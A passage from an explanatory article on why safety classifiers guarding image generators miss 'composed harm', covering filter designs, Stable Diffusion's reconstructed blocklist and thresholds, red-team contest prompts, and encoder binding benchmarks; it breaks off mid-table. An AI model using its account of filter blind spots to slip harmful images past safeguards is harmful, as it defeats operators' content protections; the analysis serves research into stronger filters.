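# Compositional blind spots in the safety classifiers that guard generative models

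## What do the safety filters around image generators read?

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. Companies that run these generators use safety filters, which are classifiers, usually neural networks, that allow or block a prompt, a finished picture or both. A prompt filter reads only the text, an image filter reads only the picture, and a joint filter reads the two together.

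Most of the familiar cases involve explicit harm, where the rules forbid at least one part of the content by itself, such as a swastika. In composed harm, every part is permitted but the combination is harmful. For example, drawings of people and drawings of rats are both acceptable, but a drawing that likens an ethnic group to rats is hate propaganda. Whether a filter can catch that depends first on what information it receives. Many filters receive only a list of numbers that another network, an encoder, has computed from the image. Researchers have found that widely used encoders often fail to preserve which attribute belongs to which object, so the filters may have the same weakness.

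### One request through a deployed generator

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company's own safety report from September 2026, describes filters at every stage. (OpenAI has since brought out a successor. In OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) the company put the output of ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its developer interface at 4 billion images a week.)

When a user uploads a photograph and asks for a change to it, a language model checks the request against OpenAI's policies before it reaches the generator, and can refuse it. This prompt filter is a recent upgrade from the simpler text classifiers described in OpenAI's April 2026 card, *ChatGPT Images 2.0*. Next, a "safety reasoning model" checks all the text and images entering the generator. OpenAI also lists a combined analysis of the uploaded picture and the prompt, meant to catch malicious edits, which makes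 this stage a joint filter. The generator then draws the picture, and the safety reasoning model checks the result before the user gets it. OpenAI does not specify whether the model also receives the prompt at this last step, so it could be an image filter or a joint one, and the difference might matter quite a bit for composed harm.

OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts it had written to produce forbidden pictures. With the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a harmless picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. The last figure makes the filters look slightly better than they are, because the generator itself often produced harmless pictures. Excluding those harmless results, the filters stopped about 95% of the rest. The same calculation gives over 99% for the sexual category and only about 78%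 for the category of violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, though the number of prompts varies by category and some of these rates may be based on few cases.

Every prompt in that test was hostile, so the results don't show how often the filters block harmless requests. OpenAI's earlier *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports that rate. The company reused thousands of conversations in which hired testers had tried to get around the safeguards. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system avoided forbidden output in 95.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. Letting the chat model refuse as well raised the first figure by only 1.6 points, to 97.1%, but more than doubled wrongful refusals, to 14.4%.

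### Encoders, CLIP and cosine similarity

An encoder turns a text or an image into a list of numbers, its embedding. A single number in the list rarely has a meaning anyone can name. What the designers care about is how close two embeddings are, and the usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which records how nearly they point in the same direction. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lists' lengths:

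cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

If a picture has the embedding (3, 4) and a caption has the embedding (4, 3), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A second caption at (4, −3) gives 12 − 12 = 0, so by this measure it has nothing in common with the picture. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and doubling every number in an embedding doesn't change it. Real embeddings contain many more numbers, often 768.

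Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, that place captions and pictures in the same space so that they can be compared. The team trained it on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying texts, which they had gathered with 500,000 web queries, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). Training raises the cosine similarity of each matching pair and lowers that of the mismatched ones.

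The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) gives the exact rule. Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. For image i, with similarity s(i, k) to caption k, the loss (the quantity that training tries to shrink) is

loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

where τ is a scaling factor that the model learns along the way. Say a batch holds two pairs and τ is 0.1. If the picture scores 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with the other, its own caption gets 73% of the total and the loss is 0.31. If training pushes the 0.3 up to 0.5, the share becomes 95% and the loss falls to 0.05. CLIP applies the same rule in the other direction, from captions to images. The target is a relative one: the right caption only has to beat whichever other captions happen to be in the batch.

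### Four ways to build a filter

The simplest design compares a picture with a fixed list of forbidden concepts. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released to the public in 2022, came with such a filter but almost no documentation for it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues reconstructed the filter from the code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). It uses CLIP's image encoder to turn each finished picture into an embedding, then computes that embedding's cosine similarity to 17 stored embeddings, one for each concept. Each stored embedding came from running a word or short phrase through CLIP's text encoder. If the similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's own threshold, the user gets a black image.

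The developers had released only the numbers, without the words behind them, so Rando and colleagues ran long word lists through the same text encoder and looked for exact matches. They recovered 15 of the 17, and found the other two in a list that the data provider LAION had posted elsewhere.

| Threshold | Concepts |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | "sexual" |
| 0.19 | "nude", "naked", "nsfw", "porn", "explicit content", "uncensored" and three vulgar or anatomical words |
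| 0.20 | one anatomical word |
| 0.21 | "sex", "18+", "naked breast" and two anatomical terms |
| 0.22 | a phrase for child nudity |

CLIP's scores between pictures and texts are typically low even for good matches, so the thresholds are lower than the 0.96 in the toy example. All 17 concepts concern sex or nudity. The list has no entry for violence or for a relation between two things.

Pictures of children are a partial exception. The filter has three further embeddings, for "young girl", "young child" and "little girl", and it lowers the 17 thresholds by 0.01 when a picture comes close to any of the three. This is in effect a hand-made rule for one kind of composed harm, since a child is a permitted subject and a picture just under the nudity thresholds would otherwise pass. The rule is very crude because both signals come from a single embedding of the whole picture, and the filter has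 no separate check on whether the two concepts apply to the same figure.

Other developers keep CLIP's image encoder and replace the list with a small classifier trained on labelled pictures. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes two that recur in research on image safety. Q16 compares a picture's embedding with two others and assigns the picture to the closer one. Those two began as the embeddings of plain sentences, one for a positive image and one for a negative image, and were adjusted to separate 2,941 pictures with moral ratings. MultiHeaded has five linear classifiers on top of CLIP, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Each computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, using weights learned from 800 AI-generated pictures.

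Training lets such a filter cover far more than 17 phrases, but its output still depends on the picture only through the embedding, so it could not distinguish a harmful picture from a harmless one with the same embedding. Four of the five conventional image filters that Qu and colleagues tested use CLIP. The fifth, NudeNet, is a nudity detector trained separately on about 160,000 images.

A text classifier checks the prompt before the generator makes an image. One example is urtho's *Qwen3-CSAM-Guard-0.6b-v1*, a filter for image services that flags requests for child sexual abuse material. It consists of a text encoder with a small two-layer classifier on top. Larger services return several scores at once. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a classifier that accepts images as well as text and returns a flag and a score for each of a fixed set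 of categories. A filter that reads only text is quick, but it cannot check an uploaded photograph or anything the generator adds that the user never mentioned.

The newest design uses a vision-language model, a generative model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The operator writes the rules in ordinary language and the model applies them. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built one that takes a picture and a policy with nine categories, each listing what content should not include and what it can include. The model returns a rating of safe or unsafe, a category and a written rationale. To make the model depend on the policy, they took pictures labeled unsafe, rewrote the policy to permit the category in question, and changed the label to safe. A model that ignored the policy would get those examples wrong.

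LlavaGuard is still an image filter, because it reads text from the operator but not the user's prompt. Meta's model in *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) is a joint filter, because it reads a set of guidelines, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's, and the whole conversation, including the user's image. Meta's later Llama Guard 4 also takes text and images together. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the company's internal Safety Reasoner, which applies written policies to image generation, among other things, and reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of computing power in some launches.

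These models still use image encoders. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety*, a guard built on Google's Gemma 3, takes in pictures through SigLIP, an encoder trained like CLIP on matching images and texts. LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model, uses CLIP's own image encoder. But the language model typically receives many embeddings for different patches of the picture, while Q16 receives one for the whole picture. The patch embeddings could therefore keep more information about how the picture is arranged, though this needs to be tested.

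### How researchers test image filters

UnsafeBench illustrates the usual method. Qu and colleagues took 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for its DALL·E generator, including hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content and spam, and used a language model to help turn the definitions into 158 search terms. They searched LAION-5B, a collection of images from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. Three of the researchers then labelled the results by hand. After they dropped unclear images, 10,146 remained, of which 4,048 were unsafe. Agreement between the labellers was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect), so some of the filter errors counted in the benchmark are probably disagreements about labels.

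The hate category has 160 unsafe and 830 safe images. Qu and colleagues published error rates on it for Q16 and for GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI vision-language model, and these rates can be converted to approximate error counts.

| Hate category | Q16 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 111 | 137 |
| Harmful, passed | 49 | 23 |
| Harmless, flagged | 138 | 353 |
| Harmless, passed | 692 | 477 |
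| Recall | 69% | 86% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 43% |
| Precision | 45% | 28% |

Recall is the share of harmful items that a filter flags (111 of 160 for Q16). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (138 of 830 for Q16), and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful (111 of 249 for Q16). GPT-4V caught more of the hateful images than Q16 did, but it also flagged nearly half of the rest.

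Precision depends on how common harmful images are. If one picture in a thousand were hateful and Q16 kept the same error rates, about 0.4% of its flags would be correct. Its false positive rate on ordinary traffic would presumably be lower, since the harmless images in UnsafeBench turned up in searches for harmful ones and many are near misses. Still, at 4 billion images a week, a 1% false positive rate could block close to 40 million harmless pictures.

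Qu and colleagues mostly report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. GPT-4V had the best overall score, 0.71, among the filters that covered every category. It scored 0.61 when the prompt left out the category definitions, which is some evidence that the definitions help. The researchers also trained three filters of their own on UnsafeBench. Of these, a classifier on CLIP features did best on held-out images from the benchmark (0.86) but worst on five outside datasets (0.75 on average). A second CLIP filter, which used adjusted text embeddings as Q16 does, scored 0.69 on the benchmark and 0.80 outside it, and a fine-tuned LLaVA scored 0.84 on both. CLIP's embeddings evidently contain plenty of information about a picture's topic.

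None of the 11 categories is for composed harm, and no label marks it. The categories sort images by topic, and the labellers filed images with several unsafe elements under the predominant one. The search method probably favours explicit harm too, since a search for the name of a harmful thing tends to return pictures of that thing. The definition of hate includes "comparing certain groups to animals/objects", which describes composed harm without using the term, so the set may well contain some such images. But the language model's examples for that category are nearly all symbols, such as the swastika and the Confederate flag. The misses that Qu and colleagues single out are also symbols: a swastika tattoo and an antisemitic caricature, which Q16 and GPT-4V both classified as safe. In each case the classifiers failed to recognise a single forbidden thing, so the low scores on hate are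 weak evidence for or against a compositional blind spot.

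## How can harmless parts make a harmful whole?

Permitted parts can combine into something harmful in at least four ways. The first is association, where two permitted objects together suggest something the rules forbid, such as drug use. The second is binding, where the harm depends on who holds what, or who does what to whom. The third is negation, where a word like "no" makes a harmless term harmful or a harmful term harmless. The fourth is harm that appears only when someone reads several inputs together, such as a photograph and the text that comes with it.

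| Kind | Harmful | Harmless | What a filter needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | a syringe with white powder | a child with white powder (flour) | knowledge of what the objects suggest together |
| Binding and roles | a child with wine, an adult with juice | a child with juice, an adult with wine | a record of who has what |
| Negation | "no clothes" | "no gun" | a record of what the "no" applies to |
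| Meaning spread over several inputs | a photo of bleach with the text "drink it" | a photo of a knife with a remark about the weather | access to both inputs, and a joint reading of them |

Researchers often group several of these together. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines a combination as a conjunction of concepts, so underage drinking becomes "kids" and "drink" and "wine". A family dinner where only the parents drink the wine also fits that definition, because it contains all three concepts.

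People also find the broad category hard to apply. For *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) ran a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that lead image generators to produce harmful pictures. Contestants labelled 164 of their own submissions an "unsafe combination of safe concepts", such as a Quran covered in ham. Five professional raters then reviewed every submission. At least two agreed on that label for only 9, and at least three for only 1. The same raters agreed much more often on sexual images, with at least three applying that label to 769 submissions, compared with the contestants' 821. So a count of "combination" cases probably depends a lot on who counts them, which is one reason to use narrower definitions.

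### What a bag of concepts can and cannot do

A bag of concepts is a representation that records which concepts are present but not how they are related. Suppose a child holds a glass of wine and an adult holds a glass of juice, and then they swap glasses. The bag contains child, adult, wine, juice and holding both before and after the swap, so any filter that uses only the bag must give the two scenes the same score, even with a bigger network or more training data.

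On a test of such matched pairs, a filter of this type would have a false positive rate equal to its recall. If it flagged 70 of 100 harmful scenes, it would also flag 70 of the 100 harmless ones. Its accuracy would be 50% at any threshold.

The problem is older than image generators. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt's work of 1961. Their example is a network with separate features for colour and shape. A red apple and a green pear shown together activate "red", "green", "apple" and "pear", and a green apple with a red pear would produce the same pattern. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn made a related argument about thought and language. They argued that a representation needs combinatorial structure as well as parts, since "Mary loves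 John" and "John loves Mary" have the same parts but mean different things.

One remedy is to tie concepts together before adding them up. If * stands for an operation that binds two vectors into a new one, the harmful scene becomes child\*wine + adult\*juice, which differs from child\*juice + adult\*wine. But this simple scheme has a gap, which *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* illustrates with stars:

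little\*star + red\*star = (little + red)\*star

The left side describes two stars, one little and one red, but the right side could also describe a single star that is both. A filter that used the same algebra would confuse a scene where one adult drinks and another drives with a scene where one adult does both. The proposed solution is to give each individual its own label and attach the individual's properties to that label. A scene graph does something similar, with a node for each object and a link for each relation between two objects.

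Still, a bag is good enough for associations. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved which functions of a set are possible when the order of its members makes no difference. If the members come from a countable collection, every such function has the form

f(X) = ρ( Σ φ(x) )

where φ turns each member x into numbers, the sum runs over all members of the set X, and ρ is some function of the total. If φ gives each concept its own slot, the total is simply a list of the concepts present, and ρ can apply any rule to that list. It can flag a syringe with white powder and pass either one alone. It can also handle larger sets, such as a Black person, a hoodie and a dark street, which Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, give as a combination that evokes a racist stereotype. None of this requires any record of who holds what.

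### What goes wrong when a filter only adds

A more limited filter gives each concept a weight, adds up the weights of the concepts present and flags any total above a threshold. This works if the filter has only one harmful combination to catch. For example, if the syringe and the powder each have a weight of 0.6 and the threshold is 1, the filter passes either object alone and flags the two together.

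The trouble starts with a second association. Suppose the filter should also flag a child with a slot machine, but should pass a child with white powder (someone is baking) and a syringe with a slot machine (odd, but harmless). Write s, p, c and m for the weights of the syringe, the powder, the child and the machine. The filter then has to satisfy four conditions:

- s + p > t
- c + m > t
- c + p ≤ t
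- s + m ≤ t

Adding the first two lines gives s + p + c + m > 2t, and adding the last two gives s + p + c + m ≤ 2t. Both can't be true, so no choice of weights can work.

Such a filter can get at most three of the four cases right. With s = 0.4, p = 0.7, c = 0.7, m = 0.4 and t = 1, it flags both harmful pairs, which score 1.1 each, and passes the syringe with the slot machine, which scores 0.8. But it also flags the child with the flour, which has the highest score, 1.4. Raising the threshold to 1.2 would let both harmful pairs pass, and the filter would still flag the child with the flour.

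Zhang and colleagues list other examples, including a mask with a bank and a car with a wine bottle. A mask in a car or a wine bottle in a bank is presumably fine. A developer could fix each conflict by adding a separate weight for the pair, but 1,000 concepts make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, which is too many to set by hand.

Negation is an even simpler case that the additive filter can't handle. Suppose it should flag "gun" and "no clothes" but pass "no gun" and "clothes". The weight of "gun" is above t, and adding "no" must bring the total down to t or below, so the weight of "no" must be negative. The weight of "clothes" is at or below t, and adding "no" must push the total above t, so the weight of "no" must also be positive, which is impossible.

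A filter that can apply any rule to the bag of concepts can tell "gun" from "no gun", since they are different bags. But it fails when a prompt mentions two things and negates one of them. "Clothes but no gun" and "a gun but no clothes" contain the same concepts and differ only in which noun the "no" applies to, so negation becomes a binding problem.

A prompt filter that interprets negation correctly may still not be enough, because the generator can misinterpret it. Quaye and colleagues describe a prompt that mentioned a slightly stubbed toe and explicitly ruled out gore, yet the generator produced a bloody picture. Even a filter that interpreted negation perfectly could reasonably have passed that prompt, so the check on the finished picture would have to catch the gore.

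### Why this doesn't yet convict any real filter

Both contradictions apply only to filters that add up concept weights, and deep networks do not work that way. MultiHeaded, one of the CLIP-based filters in UnsafeBench, does end in a weighted sum. But it adds up the numbers in an embedding, and the network that computes those numbers could respond to a combination of objects before they are summed.

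Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, tested the difference on artificial data. Each example was a pair of random vectors standing in for a text and an image, and the label depended on whether their dot product was positive or negative. Neither vector alone contains any information about the label. A linear model, which can only add, reached 52.8% accuracy on test data, where guessing gives 50%. An ordinary neural network reached 99.0%.

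So networks can learn combinations when there is nothing else to learn from, but it's much less clear that they do so on ordinary data, where simpler patterns often suffice. On seven real tasks with images and text, Hessel and Lee found that removing image-text interactions from a trained model's predictions often reduced accuracy little or not at all. Greff and colleagues cite evidence that a model that only tallies small local features can closely approximate standard image classifiers. Both findings make a compositional blind spot in safety filters more plausible, but neither involved a safety filter. The derivations show what a filter needs to catch composed harm, but only testing can establish whether a given filter lacks it.

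### When no single input contains the harm

When the meaning is spread over several inputs, a filter can fail because it never receives all of them. An image filter has no reason to block a photograph of a bottle of bleach, and a prompt filter has little reason to block the words "drink it". *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (2026) uses this pair as a typical example in its instructions to a language model that judges an image and its text together. The model is instructed to treat a pair as harmless unless the combination has virtually no reasonable harmless explanation, so a picture of a knife with a remark about the weather should pass.

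Running a prompt filter and an image filter side by side and blocking the request if either flags it can't catch even one such case without false alarms. The image filter has to pass the photograph of bleach, because it could come with a cleaning tip, and the prompt filter has to pass "drink it", because the picture could show a glass of water. Adding the two scores and applying one threshold to the total can handle a single harmful pair. But the total is still a sum of one number for the text and one for the image, so the contradiction from the syringe example arises whenever swapping the texts of two harmful pairs makes both harmless.

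Image editing is an easier case in one respect, because the finished picture contains all the parts. Zhang and colleagues consider users who upload a harmless picture of one object and ask the generator to add another, or who upload two harmless pictures and ask for a fusion. Each input is harmless, but an image filter at the last stage can check both objects together, which is an ordinary association or binding problem. In video, the parts may never appear in the same frame. *VSG-Safe*, a system for moderating generated video, therefore builds scene graphs of the entities, their attributes and their relations from content across frames.

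### Structure is not the same as world knowledge

A filter could have a perfect record of who holds what and still miss the harm, because it also has to identify which arrangements are harmful. *Don't forget to put the milk back!* (2024), a study of hazard detection for household robots, handles these two tasks separately. A scene graph from a simulator records where objects are, such as medication on the living-room floor or raw meat on the kitchen counter, but doesn't mark either as a hazard. The language model GPT-4 then classifies each entry as normal, unsafe, unsanitary or unsafe for children.

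The relative importance of background knowledge and the relations between objects seems to vary from picture to picture, though this is based on only two examples from *Symbolic image detection using scene and knowledge graphs* (2022). The paper classifies the themes of advertisements with a scene graph, which records the objects in a picture and their relations, and a knowledge graph, which stores general facts such as that bottles are related to alcohol. The knowledge graph contributed more for an advertisement about alcohol, while the scene graph contributed more for one with a sexual theme, mainly through the relations between a man, a woman, jeans and a bottle.

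Recognizing harmful associations depends mostly on knowledge. To flag a Quran covered in ham, a filter needs the information that Islam forbids pork, which no improvement in tracking objects would supply. Quaye and colleagues list gaps in religious, cultural and historical knowledge as a separate weakness, with examples such as a picture of a Muslim drinking alcohol. Zhang and colleagues include a banana with milk in their list as sexual innuendo, which many people would presumably miss too.

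If a filter passes a test picture of a syringe with white powder, it may have failed to recognise the powder, its training may not have linked the two objects to drugs, or its rules may not cover drugs at all, as with the original Stable Diffusion filter. A binding failure is one of the less likely explanations, because the harm in that picture doesn't depend on who holds what, so a missed association is not by itself evidence of a binding failure.

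The scenes with the swapped glasses are more informative. If a filter passes both, it may just have no rule about children and alcohol. If it flags both, it has evidently detected the child and the wine but not who is holding the glass, unless its operator has decided to block any picture of a child near alcohol.

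## Do encoders keep track of which attribute belongs to which object?

CLIP mostly doesn't keep track of which attribute belongs to which object, at least when it outputs one embedding for the whole picture and one for the whole caption. Newer encoders do better on ordinary photographs but still fail on tightly controlled scenes. Large vision-language models handle simple pairs of objects well and make more mistakes in crowded scenes.

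The evidence comes from harmless versions of the swapped-glasses test, which keep the parts the same and change only their arrangement. Most of the well-known scores date from 2022 and 2023 and are out of date for the best current models. They still matter for safety filters because the original Stable Diffusion filter, Q16 and MultiHeaded all run on CLIP.

### The same words in two orders

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 handmade examples, each with two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order. One caption might put a tree in a shopping cart and the other a shopping cart in a tree. The model scores how well each caption matches each photograph. It earns a point on the text score if the right caption beats the wrong one for both photographs, a point on the image score if the right photograph beats the wrong one for both captions,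 and a point on the group score if it does both.

Random guessing gets 25% on both the text score and the image score. For the group score, both correct image-text pairs must score higher than both incorrect pairs. Four scores can be ordered in 24 ways, and only 4 of those meet this condition, so chance is 4/24, or 16.7%.

| Winoground | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
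| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

CLIP's group score is below chance, but a model can score that low without systematically preferring the wrong answer. A pure bag-of-concepts model would rate both captions equally and score zero, because ties don't count as correct. A model that favours the same photograph whatever the caption also scores zero. CLIP seems to do this with very similar pictures, since its image and group scores were zero where both photographs came from the same series.

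Winoground tests more than binding, though. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual text. Some examples also depend on small or out-of-focus objects, according to *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025). A low score is therefore only moderate evidence of a binding failure.

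### Attributes, relations and word order

*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger and more targeted test called ARO, for attribution, relation and order. The test draws on Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 images with human annotations. Each case has one picture, its correct caption and a caption with two parts swapped, so random guessing scores 50%. ARO has 28,748 cases for attributes ("the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door") and 23,937 for relations.

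| ARO, accuracy (chance 50%) | CLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 62% | 88% |
| Spatial relations | 56% | 66% |
| Verbs | 61% | 56% |

BLIP, a later model also trained on captioned pictures, was good at matching attributes to objects but barely beat guessing on who does what to whom. Shown a horse eating grass, it gave 81% probability to "the grass is eating the horse". A filter with the same weakness might recognize that the wine is red but confuse the person pouring it with the person drinking it.

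Another part of ARO tests whether a model can pick the correct caption over four reordered versions of it, so chance is 20%. CLIP picked the correct one 46% of the time on captions from COCO and 59% on captions from Flickr30k, two standard collections of captioned photographs. Its embeddings evidently contain some information about word order, so calling them a "bag of concepts" is an approximation.

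Yuksekgonul and colleagues then tested how much this weakness affects retrieval, the ordinary task of finding the right picture for a caption or the right caption for a picture. They shuffled all the words in the captions and, in a separate experiment, cut the pictures into nine patches and shuffled those. Most models lost very little accuracy. A standard retrieval benchmark would therefore miss the problem almost entirely, and a moderation benchmark that sorts pictures by topic could easily miss it too.

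More recent text encoders show a similar pattern. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) ran 190 search queries against a large video collection and measured how much the ranking of results changed when they edited the query. Reducing a query to its nouns or keywords changed the ranking a lot, while shuffling the remaining words changed it less. They shuffled only these shortened queries, so the result is somewhat weaker evidence about word order in full sentences.

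### On, under, left and right

Visual Genome pictures are cluttered, and some arrangements are far more common than others. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) avoids both problems with What'sUp, a set of 820 photographs taken for the purpose. They form 205 sets of four, each showing one household object in four positions relative to another, such as a mug on, under, left of and right of a table. The camera was kept on a tripod. For each photograph, the model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

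The smaller of two CLIP models scored 31.0% and the larger scored 26.1%. The best of the 18 models, a version of BLIP further trained to answer questions about pictures, scored 47.8%. People scored 100% on a sample.

As a control, Kamath and colleagues recoloured the object in some of the photographs and offered four captions with different colours. The CLIP models got every one right, and the researchers suggest that the models learn to attach colours to objects better than they learn spatial relations. The control may be too easy to support that. When only one object changes colour, a model can choose the right caption by detecting "red" and "mug" without linking them. Testing whether a model links colours to objects requires at least two objects whose colours could be swapped. The control does show that CLIP recognised the objects and colours in these photographs, so its failure on prepositions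 isn't caused by failing to recognise the objects.

### Why training rewards a bag of concepts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that CLIP's training does little to make the encoders represent structure, because the other captions in a batch rarely contain the same words.

Suppose the encoders represent only a bag of concepts, and they are trained on a batch of two image-caption pairs with the scaling factor τ at 0.1. A picture of a horse eating grass scores 0.5 with its own caption and 0.1 with a caption about a parked bus. The right caption gets 98% of the total and the loss is 0.02, so training has almost nothing left to correct. If the second caption were "the grass is eating the horse", both captions would contain the same concepts and score 0.5. The right one would get 50% and the loss would be 0.69. Training could reduce that loss only if the encoders began to represent who eats what.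 But a random batch of captions from the web will hardly ever contain such a pair.

The retrieval experiment fits this explanation, since the loss essentially trains the model to do retrieval. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment in which replacing training captions with bags of words did not significantly harm the model's ability to classify pictures.

The most direct test is to add the missing captions to the training batch. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with similar-looking pictures and with captions whose nouns, adjectives or verb phrases they had swapped. With the resulting model, NegCLIP, scores rose from 62% to 71% on attributes, from 63% to 81% on relations and from 46% to 86% on COCO word order.

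But on What'sUp, NegCLIP reached only 34.4%, against 31.0% for the CLIP model it started from. It was trained on captions with swapped nouns, adjectives and verbs, but not prepositions, so it apparently learned those particular swaps rather than how to track structure in general. Kamath and colleagues also point out that only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, a web collection of about two billion, contain a common spatial preposition. That is still around 4 million captions, but many are ambiguous ("left" may be from the viewer's or the subject's point of view) or predictable without the picture, as with a house above water. Extra training on captions with prepositions didn't dramatically improve the results either. The batch explanation is probably right but incomplete.

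### Tests that a model could pass without the picture

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raised a serious objection to many of these benchmarks in *SugarCrepe*. Researchers had usually made the wrong captions by using rules to swap or replace words, and the results often read oddly, as in "Olives and grapes inside a plate." Hsieh and colleagues had two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar, each choose the better-sounding caption. On 9 of 10 existing tasks, including those in ARO, a text-only model beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

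The design of Winoground and What'sUp avoids this objection. Each Winoground caption matches only one of two pictures, so a model that ignores the pictures scores zero. In What'sUp, each preposition is correct equally often.

For ARO, the objection mainly casts doubt on high scores. A model can reach 88% partly by rejecting strange sentences. But CLIP scored 56% on spatial relations even though the text alone offered clues, which if anything makes its failure look worse.

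Hsieh and colleagues repaired the test by having ChatGPT write fluent, sensible wrong captions for COCO pictures and removing by hand any that were true. They then discarded examples until the wrong caption sounded better than the right one as often as it sounded worse. On the new test, both text-only models fell to about 50%, which is chance.

CLIP still had difficulty with swaps. The version with the most widely used small image encoder, ViT-B/32, scored 91% when the wrong caption named a different object, but only 61% when it swapped two objects and 64% when it swapped two attributes. People scored 99% or 100% on all three. The best scores among the 17 models were 67% on swapped objects and 75% on swapped attributes, and OpenAI's largest model did no better than its smallest on either.

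NegCLIP's gains shrank much more. On the old-style swaps, it scored 94%, about 26 points above a CLIP model with the same extra training but no swapped captions. On the repaired swaps, its advantage fell to 4.5 points (75.3% against 70.8%). Most of the apparent improvement came from learning to spot odd captions.

*No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) describes the repaired test, SugarCrepe, as hackable too and treats its successor, SugarCrepe++, as more reliable. SugarCrepe++ adds a second correct caption in different words, so a model can't succeed just by noticing which caption has unusual wording.

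### Do newer encoders do better?

Encoders keep track of this somewhat on photographs. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria et al., 2026) compared CLIP with Perception Encoder, a 2025 encoder pair with an updated training recipe. CLIP scored 63.3% on the swapped captions in SugarCrepe, and Perception Encoder scored 76.8%.

They also built a stricter test from computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The software draws a scene, then redraws it with one property swapped between two objects, so "a red sphere and a blue cylinder" becomes "a blue sphere and a red cylinder" and everything else stays the same. The test has 1,000 examples each for colour, size, material and quantity. Miranda and colleagues use Winoground's group score, so chance is again 16.7%.

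| Encoder pair | Average group score | Colour only |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Perception Encoder | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| Perception Encoder, giant | 3.8 | 5.8 |

The largest encoders score barely higher than the smaller ones. NegCLIP scored 1.8, which again suggests that its training taught it a narrow skill. These scenes look nothing like web photographs, which may lower the scores a little, but the same encoders did far better on colour when Miranda and colleagues matched phrases to parts of the picture separately. So the encoders could recognise the colours and shapes well enough.

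Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score is too harsh. They propose checking whether the total score of the two correct image-caption pairs exceeds that of the two incorrect pairs. Random guessing passes this test half the time. They applied both measures to Winoground and to ColorSwap, a similar test that swaps colours.

| | Winoground, group | Winoground, matching | ColorSwap, group | ColorSwap, matching |
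|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7 | 50 | 16.7 | 50 |
| CLIP | 7.3 | 60.0 | 12.0 | 77.7 |
| SigLIP | 13.0 | 69.5 | 37.0 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8 | 91.4 | 91.1 | 97.4 |

The matching scores are good evidence that CLIP and SigLIP embeddings contain some binding information, especially for colour. But the group score seems closer to what a filter needs. Suppose picture 1 matches caption A and picture 2 matches caption B, with these similarities:

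| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Picture 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

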